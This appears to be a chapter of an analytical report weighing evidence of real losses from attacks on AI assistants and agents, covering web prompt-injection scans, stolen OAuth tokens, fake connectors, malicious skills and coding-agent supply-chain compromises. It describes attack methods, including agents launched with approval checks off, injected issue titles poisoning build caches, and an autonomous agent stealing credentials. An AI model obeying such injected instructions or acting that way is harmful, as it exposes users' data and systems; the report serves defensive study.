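A vendor's logs may also not go back far enough to show whether anyone used a flaw. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, 135 days later. If a vendor keeps its logs for 90 days and searches them on the day of the fix, it will miss the first six weeks after the report and everything before the report. CoSnitch stayed open for about eight months after Varonis reported it. These delays don't suggest that anyone used the flaws, but outsiders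 can't tell whether a vendor's search covered the whole period unless the vendor states how long it keeps its logs.

A vendor's failure to find exploitation is stronger evidence if its search was thorough. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 10% chance that somebody exploited a flaw before the fix. If the vendor's search would have caught 90% of such cases, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would have caught 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. A vendor's statement that it found nothing could fit either case.

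Thefts do come to light in other ways. Criminals who steal customer records often demand a ransom or offer the records for sale, and the victim may then trace the leak to its assistant. Because such thefts can surface this way, there is some reason to think there hasn't been a large wave of them. A competitor who quietly took the wholesaler's price list, or a spy who wanted one company's acquisition plans, would be less likely to be discovered.

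When a vendor reports "no evidence of exploitation," an analyst can reasonably classify these cases as demonstrations with no realized loss. The statement doesn't justify a likelihood of zero, especially when nobody has explained what the vendor examined.

### Attempts on the public web

Scans of the public web show how many people are planting prompt injections and what they seem to want, without relying on a vendor's logs. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, which are search services for internet-connected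 machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

Very few of the injections were related to theft. Some had more than one aim, so the figures below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or make it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
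| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine sought the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and four sought other secrets. The typical injection on the web seems meant to keep AI systems away rather than to steal data. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then, so most of these injections can't belong to a recent criminal campaign.

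Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by having 13 models summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Smaller models followed them most often, at a rate of 8% when given the page as plain text. Commercial models of undisclosed size followed only five injections in 800 runs. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model detected the injection but still followed it.

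The low rate is only partly reassuring. When the models received a page's complete code and technical headers, they almost never followed the injection, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long. The experiment also measured only whether a model could be distracted from writing a summary. A theft would also require the model to find data and send it out, and no model in the test had a mailbox to search or any way to send data.

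The security companies' findings are broadly similar. Google searched Common Crawl for a list of known phrases, sorted the matches with its Gemini model, and then had people check them. Its published example of attempted data theft was a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had yet to adopt them at scale. It reported a 32% rise in its malicious category but gave no count, so readers can't tell how many new pages that represents.

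*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection. Of the attacker aims Unit 42 saw, 14.2% were to destroy data and 9.5% were to get past AI content moderation. The examples include a page with instructions to hand over a company's contact data and another meant to make an agent buy a subscription. Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted because it has limited visibility into which methods succeed.

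Unit 42's best example is a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, and was clearly made by a real criminal who wanted money. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad-checking system. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also lists only attempts, found on live websites, including some at financial fraud and at stealing the keys that programs use to access online services.

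Unit 42's percentages are hard to compare with the counts by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring, which may well contain a larger share of dangerous pages than Common Crawl, the general web archive used for those counts. Without the underlying counts, Unit 42's 14.2% could also represent a few sites or many.

All of these scans covered only websites, which is the larger problem for a company worried about its assistant. EchoLeak arrived by email, and SearchLeak arrived in a link that could just as easily have been sent by chat message. Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes or company chats, and an attacker with a working method and a particular target would have little reason to publish the method on an open web page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that scans can miss injections on websites too, because a malicious site can show its injection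 only to certain AI agents and serve everyone else a harmless page.

The few attempts at theft that the scans turn up are also likely to be the least skilled, because the scans began with stock phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Filters look for the same phrases, so attackers who know this and care about being caught will usually avoid them. The EchoLeak email, for example, contained none of these phrases, because they would have triggered Microsoft's classifier.

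Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of their work. Data from email providers would measure the danger to companies better than a scan of another billion web pages. Microsoft's classifier, for example, already checks the content that reaches Copilot for injected instructions. Microsoft could publish how many messages the classifier blocks and how many of those tried to send data out, although these counts would miss any message written well enough to get past it.

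## What was taken through the connectors and tokens around assistants?

In the largest theft through connectors and stolen tokens, attackers took customer records from hundreds of companies in August 2025 using tokens that belonged to a website chat agent called Drift. They did not manipulate a model, so it is debatable whether the loss should be attributed to the AI.

### Standing access

To connect the assistant to the furniture wholesaler's shared drive, a salesperson clicks "Allow" on a consent screen. The drive then issues the assistant's vendor an access token through OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens. The token grants permissions, such as reading every file the salesperson can open. The vendor stores it so that the assistant can search the drive later without asking for a password. Access tokens often expire within hours, but the vendor usually also gets a refresh token, which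 it can exchange for new access tokens until somebody revokes it.

The drive normally accepts a token from anyone who presents it. A thief therefore needs neither the salesperson's password nor the code on the salesperson's phone, because the salesperson passed both checks when granting access. Querying the drive directly also bypasses the assistant's confirmation prompts and its filters for injected instructions. Vendors tend to keep their customers' tokens together, so one break-in at a vendor can give a thief access to many companies' data.

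Attackers can also take the same data by altering the connector. When the model calls the connector to send an email, the connector sends it and returns a success message. If the connector's publisher has added a line of code that sends a copy elsewhere, the model still receives the same message.

### The fake Postmark connector

Postmark sends email for other companies' software and publishes an MCP connector on GitHub. On 15 September 2025 an impersonator uploaded a copy, postmark-mcp, to npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Postmark had never published its connector there, and says the impersonator built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, then added a hidden recipient to every email. By 26 September a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages had an entry for postmark-mcp, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*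 (2025).

ATLAS lists the case as an incident, and the attack itself isn't in doubt. Koi, the security company that discovered it, found the added line in the package's code. The scale is much less certain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, that each of those represented one organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure rests on data, and Koi presents the result as a guess. If 2% of the downloads were in use, the estimate would fall to 30 organisations.

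Even the downloads are weak evidence of users. The Hacker News puts the total at 1,643, which is little more than one week at Koi's rate and includes the harmless versions. npm also counts downloads by mirror sites and security scanners, which fetch new versions even if nobody uses them. A package that went through 15 versions in two days would have had many such downloads. Those two days are also hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a trusted tool that developers had recommended to their teams and built into their daily work.

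Neither Koi nor Postmark identifies a user whose emails reached the hidden address. Some users' emails very probably did, because the code copied everything the connector sent. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted it, but that did not remove copies already on users' machines. Of the four levels of evidence, the case best fits a compromise with no documented loss, though it is about as close to a realized loss as such a case can be.

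The AI contributed little to the theft, since the same line of code in an ordinary email library would have copied the same emails. A billing program that sends invoices overnight also runs without checking for problems, which weakens Koi's argument that assistants make the problem worse because they use a tool hundreds of times without such checks. However, the people exposed had installed this package because they wanted an assistant to send their mail.

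OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes another impersonator, a June 2026 package that posed as the official MCP connector for Postgres databases. When installed, it sent details of the developer's machine, including its network name, to an outside server. The entry lists no victims.

### Salesloft Drift

Companies use Drift, a chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to talk with visitors to their websites. Many connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift stored a token for each connection.

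Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' tokens. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft maintains the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That is fair if "Drift" means the chat software, but less so if it includes the AWS environment where the tokens were kept.

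From 8 to 18 August, the thief used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, user details and records of possible sales, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief then searched the exports for more credentials: AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think credentials were the main aim. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google added that the thief had also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

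The fullest account from a victim is by Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites and used Drift to let visitors contact it. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and, over the next few days, worked out how much data it held and how fast a program could extract it. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, and it reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs.

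The thief took mostly contact details and ordinary support correspondence from Cloudflare. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send it keys or passwords, but some had pasted them into their support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Customers may also have pasted in credentials for other companies' services, which Cloudflare couldn't replace, so it told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

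Google told The Hacker News in August 2025 that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Drift breach. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News. They included security companies. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) lists SpyCloud and PagerDuty as well as the three companies in its title. The true figure is probably well above 22, since Cloudflare writes of hundreds of companies and many firms have no duty to announce the loss of some support tickets. But not every Drift customer lost Salesforce data. Elastic, a search software company, investigated without having been notified and found that its Salesforce account was untouched but one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email.

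The compromise also disrupted business. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, so Drift's customers had no chat agent on their websites for eleven days. Salesforce also disabled its connection to Salesloft's main product, where Mandiant found no sign of compromise, and restored it on 7 September. Cloudflare pulled in staff from its security, IT, legal and communications teams, disconnected every outside product from Salesforce and issued new secrets for all of them. It gives no figure for the cost of this work.

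### Where the stolen credentials may have led

In March 2026 Telus Digital, the outsourcing arm of a Canadian telecoms company, confirmed that intruders had got into some of its systems. The attackers say they found the login for its Google cloud account in the Drift data, according to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*. They say they used it to download a large database, searched that for more logins and took almost a petabyte of data. SC Media's *Telus Digital affirms hack following ShinyHunters assertions* reports that Telus Digital rejected a $65 million ransom demand.

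Telus Digital confirmed only the intrusion. The link to Drift and the petabyte figure come from ShinyHunters, which Krebs on Security (2025) describes as an amorphous group known for breaking into cloud platforms and posting stolen databases. A group demanding a ransom has reasons to exaggerate how much it stole, but little to gain from inventing where it found a password. The story also fits what Larsen and colleagues saw the thief searching for seven months earlier. The link is therefore plausible, but an analyst should record the intrusion as a possible consequence of the Drift theft and not add the petabyte to Drift's total. The $65 million is a demand that the company refused, so it isn't a measure of loss.

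A similar breach involved Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep track of their dealings with customers and also connects to Salesforce. In November 2025 Salesforce disclosed that attackers might have reached customers' data through Gainsight's connection. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight had itself been a victim of the Drift theft in August. A security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) describes a sequence in which each breach opens the way to the next, but Gainsight's involvement in the Drift theft doesn't prove that the attackers used data stolen then to get in.

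Whatever its link to the Drift case, the Gainsight case shows that a thief can reach the same kind of data in the same way through a product that isn't a chat agent. This is the best available evidence that the AI in Drift didn't contribute to the loss.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026. Vercel (2026) traces it to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one of Vercel's employees had used. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) largely agrees. The tool was an office suite, released in June 2025, in which agents made presentations and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. The attack went roughly as follows:

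1. In about February 2026 password-stealing malware infected Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro.
2. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment and shut that environment down. By then the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens.
3. The attacker used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there.
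4. From that account the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include keys and database passwords. Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive" only because customers hadn't marked them for extra protection. It told those customers to replace any credentials the variables contained.

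Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number more, but gives no figures. It doesn't report whether or how the attacker used the credentials. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it established that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, which would have exposed far more companies. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it. Vercel warned that the theft from Context.ai might affect hundreds of users at many organisations, but neither company names another victim.

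A vendor's first account of a breach can be incomplete, as it was in this case. In March Context.ai hired a forensic firm, stopped the intrusion and informed the one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the attacker had probably also taken users' tokens. An analyst reading a statement from Context.ai in March would have had no reason to list Vercel as affected. Vercel wasn't a customer, but one of its employees had signed up for a consumer product from Context.ai with a work account.

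Neither company reports any fault in a model's behavior here. Arcade, an agent security company, argues that the failure was a decades-old one, "not prompt injection", in which an outside application becomes a valuable target because it stores many powerful tokens. Arcade has a commercial interest in how companies manage such tokens, but the two official accounts support its description.

The case for blaming the AI rests on how much access the tool had. Context.ai writes that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings apparently let an individual do this. A program that only makes slides has little reason to ask for someone's mail and files. An agent that finds last month's figures, builds the slides and sends them out needs wide access, and users who want it to work will tend to grant it. If so, agents make the ordinary token problem bigger even when the model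 does nothing unusual. But one employee's decision is weak evidence of a general trend, and people granted excessive permissions to ordinary applications long before agents existed.

### Malicious OpenClaw skills

OpenClaw's users get their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones to 824, though their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal found 314 malicious skills from a single publisher (VirusTotal, 2026). Koi's and VirusTotal's counts probably overlap, so adding them together would count some skills twice.

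Most of the skills in the main campaign Koi reported worked by deceiving a person. For example, a skill for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet came with professional-looking instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents, keys for logging in to other machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware also describes the skills it examined as a social engineering trick.

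A few skills needed no such help. Two for the betting site Polymarket had working search functions, but each search also ran a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the machine. Another skill, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw keeps its credentials and sent the contents away.

ClawHub responded to the early reports by screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available between February and May 2026. One got past the scanners because 22 megabytes of padding made its file too large for many of them to process. Another posed as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher commission. A third had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet before a new token launched, and the publisher could buy that token first at the lowest price.

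None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost anything, or gives a total. In February the trade site Crypto News Navigator reported that there were no clear accounts of cryptocurrency theft through ClawHub. That was early, and theft victims may never learn which program was used to steal from them. In eight hours, 16 users ran the code in Jamieson O'Reilly's harmless test skill, so it would be surprising if hundreds of malicious skills had no victims. But for most of these skills, the public reports document only that criminals published malware, which is an attempt in the wild.

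Whether the AI mattered depends partly on who carried out the fake installation step. Koi and OpenSourceMalware describe a person following the instructions, as people do with poisoned developer tools and other fake downloads. Unit 42 describes both users and agents following them. If an agent runs the command itself, the attack relies on the model following untrusted text, much as prompt injection does. The agent clearly mattered in the two money-making skills, since neither scheme would have worked without an agent to give the advice or send the funds.

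### Does the loss belong to the AI?

Whether the losses in these cases count depends on which of two reasonable tests is used. The narrow test counts a loss only if a model's behaviour was a necessary step in the attack. The broad test counts any loss where the attacker got in through access granted to an AI product, whatever the model did.

| Case | Loss on record | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
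| Salesloft Drift | Salesforce data and credentials; 22 companies confirmed by early September 2025 | No | Yes |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Credentials of an undisclosed number of Vercel customers | No | Yes |
| Fake Postmark connector | None documented, though copied emails are very likely | No | Yes |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | None documented | Some skills | Yes |
| Telus Digital | Confirmed breach | No | Only if the criminals' account is true |
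| Gainsight | Possible access to more than 200 companies' Salesforce data | No | No |

The number of documented losses is zero under the narrow test and two under the broad test, or three with Telus Digital. Counting organisations instead of cases raises the broad total to at least 23 (the 22 companies plus Vercel) and possibly more than 700. Nearly all of these come from Drift, so a chart of "organisations harmed through AI agents" could change by hundreds depending on whether it counts that website chatbot.

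Kumar and colleagues' registry gives each campaign one record, however many victims it has, and each record states whether the agent acted or was only the target. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, and 124 of those 380 involved realized harm. AI was the target in 69 records, 29 of which involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against counting these 69 as agent action but keep them in the registry.

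The broad test suits a company deciding whether to connect an assistant at all. Cloudflare lost its support cases because it had connected Drift to Salesforce, and the harm to its customers is the same even if a different product could have caused it. The narrow test is better for choosing defences, because even a perfect prompt-injection filter would have prevented none of the documented losses in the table.

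Limiting the tokens to Drift's own internet addresses might have blocked the thief. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and it lists the thief's addresses separately. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, the thief's logins from elsewhere would have failed. But the thief had also been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to send the same requests from there.

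## What have attacks through coding agents cost?

The most damaging documented attack involving coding agents exposed the credentials of more than 1,700 software developers in August 2025. Attackers then used some of those credentials to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. The malware also ran the victims' own coding agents to search for secrets, but the agents found only a small part of what the malware stole. In a much less damaging attack six months later, an attacker probably got into Cline, which makes a coding agent, by manipulating an agent in its build system.

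### Why coding agents are exposed

A coding agent on a developer's machine usually runs with the developer's permissions, so its commands can reach source code, saved passwords and the keys to the company's cloud accounts. It also works with a lot of material from strangers, such as open-source packages and bug reports, and sometimes just opening it is dangerous. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in the software behind Amazon Q, its coding assistant. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings files could run automatically. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz disclosed the flaw, and attackers could have used it to steal cloud credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories*.

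Companies also run agents in build systems, which test and release software automatically. On GitHub, a project can define jobs that start whenever somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) or proposes a change to the code. Each job runs on a machine, usually temporary, called a runner. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold cloud credentials, keys for other companies' services, and the tokens that publish the project's packages. Publishing tokens are especially valuable to a thief, who can use them to send an update to everyone who installs the package.

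On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can usually write a bug report. An agent that sorts these reports has to read them, so their wording can affect what it does, whereas it makes little difference to a traditional automated job that follows a fixed script.

Microsoft found prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors, but it identifies no victim. In one repository, an attacker used an issue disguised as a feature request to get an agent to add hidden code to a documentation page. The attacker also told the agent to propose the result as a change to the project. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the page would have stolen its visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a major project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it to test the method. This case is more serious than most of what scans of the public web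 found, because the attacker wrote the instructions for one particular agent's tools and the agent followed at least some of them.

### Amazon Q

The Amazon Q extension adds Amazon's assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to MITRE, an outsider added malicious code to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025, and Amazon released it to customers four days later in version 1.84.0. The code was supposed to start the Amazon Q agent on the customer's machine with approval prompts turned off and have it delete the customer's files and cloud resources.

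AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the settings of Amazon's build service. The outsider used the token to commit the code, which the release process then included automatically. The outsider got in without manipulating a model, and meant to use the agent only for the deleting.

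Version 1.84.0 was probably available for about six days. MITRE says the clean version was out by 25 July, but AWS had already announced it on 23 July in the first edition of its bulletin, which survives in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Withdrawing 1.84.0 didn't remove it from machines that already had it, so AWS told customers to update.

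AWS says the malicious code failed because of a syntax error. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the attacker's code started when the extension did, but the error made its call to the agent fail. So the code ran on customers' machines but achieved nothing.

This is better evidence of no harm than a vendor's statement that it found no exploitation, because it doesn't depend on a search of customers' logs. AWS only had to inspect one piece of code, which should fail the same way everywhere, and outsiders can check that code because the repository is public.

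In its bulletin of 23 July, AWS wrote that somebody had "attempted" a potentially unapproved code change. By 25 July it had revised the bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed malicious code to customers. An analyst who read only the first version would have recorded the incident as an attempt in the wild.

The compromise is confirmed, but there is no evidence that it destroyed anything belonging to customers. AWS repaired its code and replaced credentials, but has not reported what that work cost. It is hard to say how bad the attack would have been without the error, because nobody knows how often the agent would have followed the attacker's instructions. An attack on another tool less than six weeks later gives some idea, because it ran Amazon Q and two other agents in much the same way.

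### The Nx packages

Nx is a software build tool with 4.6 million weekly npm downloads, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. An attacker stole the project's npm publishing token through a flaw in one of its GitHub jobs, then released malicious versions of the packages. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions went up on the evening of 26 August 2025 and stayed available for just over five hours.

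The malware collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other credentials from each machine. It then uploaded them to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could copy them.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* has the fullest count of the losses:

- More than 1,700 users had secrets published, including at least one GitHub token each. Over 2,000 of the secrets were unique and verified.
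- Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.
- A few days later, over 500 more repositories from a single organisation appeared through two compromised users.

These numbers are much firmer than Koi's estimate for the fake Postmark connector, because Wiz counted actual repositories and collected the leaked data from over a thousand cases. If anything, they are too low, because the malware may also have gathered secrets on other machines but failed to upload them.

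#### How far the agents obeyed

The malware searched each machine for the coding agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and had it list files that might be worth taking. Ordinary code then uploaded the files. This method was simpler than an indirect prompt injection because the instructions reached the agent as if the user had typed them.

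Using the victims' coding agents to search for files didn't work very well. About half the victims had at least one of the agents installed, and some of those installations had no credit left or weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could search made almost a quarter of its runs fail. In many other cases, an agent searched only the folder containing Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

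The attacker kept rewriting the request during the attack. One version described the agent as an authorised security tester, but Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals.

The agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique working secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms, and had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency. The agents probably accounted for under 5% of the more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole attack, so the losses would have been almost as large if none of the victims had had a coding agent.

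The refusal rate is also weak evidence of how Amazon Q's agent would have responded in July's near miss. Listing files is a far milder request than deleting them, so the agent might well have refused the destructive instructions more often. But an attack that fails on half of a large number of machines is still disastrous for the owners of the rest.

#### What the stolen tokens led to

GitHub removed the public repositories within about a day, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the removal. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, which cut the share to about 5% by the evening of 30 August. When Wiz published its analysis, over 40% of the leaked npm tokens (nearly 100) were still valid, and an attacker could have used any of them to start another attack on a package's users.

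When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack affected them. The leaked secrets were in employees' own GitHub accounts, often outside the employer's logs.

Google describes an attack on an unnamed company that began when an employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on. The add-on updated itself and ran the malware, which published the employee's GitHub token. Somebody used the token to enter the company's GitHub account the same day. Two days later a group that Google calls UNC6426 searched the account and found the credentials of an automated service. On the third day it used them to get into the company's AWS account, through a link that let GitHub jobs deploy software there.

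That link should have allowed only deployment, but its permissions were broad enough for UNC6426 to create a new administrator. The group then copied files, permanently shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed three days after the first infection and quickly removed the intruders. Google gives no figure for the cost or the length of any outage.

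This is the clearest documented case of attackers causing destruction with a stolen developer token. Coding agents have caused similar deletions without an attacker, as at Replit.

The coding agent probably made no difference even to the theft. According to a diagram in Google's report, AI helped the malware identify files of interest, but the text says only that the malware tried to use the agent to search the machine. Wiz found that the malware's ordinary code took GitHub tokens directly, so the company would most likely have lost this token even without the agent.

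The same Google report covers the theft of several million dollars from a cryptocurrency company in 2025. It began when a developer used an "AI-assisted" code editor to work with a malicious archive and ended up running the code inside. Google doesn't say that the assistant ran the code or recommended it. Unless evidence emerges that it did either, the money doesn't belong in a total of losses through coding agents.

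### Cline

In the Cline case, by contrast, the attack probably did come through an agent. Cline makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, it added a GitHub job that used another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to read and answer new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and Claude Code could run commands.

Cline's *Post-mortem* explains how an attacker could get from an issue to a release:

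1. The attacker puts instructions in an issue's title, and the agent follows them and runs the attacker's code.
2. That code tampers with files in the project's cache, which GitHub keeps so that later jobs can reuse them.
3. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads those files, giving the attacker control of a job that holds publishing tokens.

The issue-handling job could read the project's code but not change it, so anyone reviewing its permissions might have considered it fairly safe. But the cache connected it to a much more powerful job. The tokens for test versions could also publish the versions ordinary users install.

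The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no useful answer, Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, published the details in *Clinejection* on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Cline had relied on an npm management page that showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

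On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, without users' permission. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours.

#### How sure is the prompt injection?

The evidence for the injection is good but circumstantial. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent ran the planted code every time. Khan also found failed nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the result of cache tampering, possibly with Khan's own published tool. But neither Khan nor Cline identifies the issue that carried the attack or a log showing that the agent followed it. Khan calls the issue-handling job the most obvious path and says it's unclear whether the intruder took it. News coverage still tends to treat the injection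 as established. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from the grith.ai blog, states it as fact in the headline.

Without that path, an intruder would have needed another way to run code in the project's jobs, so injection is by far the most likely explanation. An analyst can reasonably count the case as an injection as long as the entry is marked "probable".

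#### The damage

The 4,000 in the headline is a count of downloads. As with the fake Postmark connector, some of these may have been automatic copies and scans, so the number of affected developers is probably lower. It isn't zero, though, because Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Cline says the effect on users was low and nobody's data was taken. Its comparison of the two versions supports the claim that the package itself stole nothing. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) gives the same facts but lists the release as malicious code, which seems fair for software that secretly installs an agent able to run commands on the machine.

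Cline suffered a realized loss, since someone stole a publishing token and used it to change what its customers received. Kumar and colleagues have a record of an exposed release token and an unauthorised package that matches this case, and they code it as realized harm in which an agent acted. Their threshold for harm is low, because they also count the 16 people who ran Jamieson O'Reilly's harmless test skill, where a stranger's code ran on their machines without consent.

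If the injection happened as Khan suspects, this case also meets the narrow test for attributing a loss to AI, because the attack depended on the agent following instructions in the issue. None of the documented losses through connectors and tokens met that test.

The loss was small largely because of what the thief chose to publish. The thief could have used the token to publish a password stealer like the one in Nx. Cline's editor extension, which has over 5 million installs, was exposed to the same attack until Cline replaced its tokens on 9 February. Cline checked every release since December and found no other unauthorised version.

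### Later attacks on build systems

A few days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking build jobs at seven well-known open-source projects. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on a Claude model. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account ran its code at five of the seven and stole credentials with permission to change projects' code.

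Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. Stéphane Robert, who noticed the damage at the time, reports that the attacker stole an access token, deleted all of Trivy's releases and published a malicious editor extension. At awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker stole a token with permission to change the repository.

Trivy and awesome-go were real victims, but the attacker's own agent broke into them through ordinary mistakes in their GitHub jobs.

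The campaign also attacked other people's agents. It tried prompt injection on a job that used Claude at a project called ambient-code, and Orca Security reports that the attempt was detected and blocked. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found malicious issues and proposed changes in two of its repositories. It says the attacker targeted both ordinary GitHub jobs and those run by language models, and that the campaign validated its existing controls. Two failures are too few to estimate how often such attacks work, but they are useful because catalogues rarely include attacks that a defence stopped.

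Victims' own agents may have contributed to a loss in one way. Pillar Security says the campaign gave developers' AI assistants instructions to carry out the crime, much as the Nx malware did. Pillar sells protection for AI systems, and it describes this part dramatically, with talk of "promptware" replacing millions of lines of attack code. The Nx figures are a reason for caution, because the use of agents in that attack also attracted a lot of attention, but conventional code took nearly everything of value.

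### The Claude Code GitHub Action

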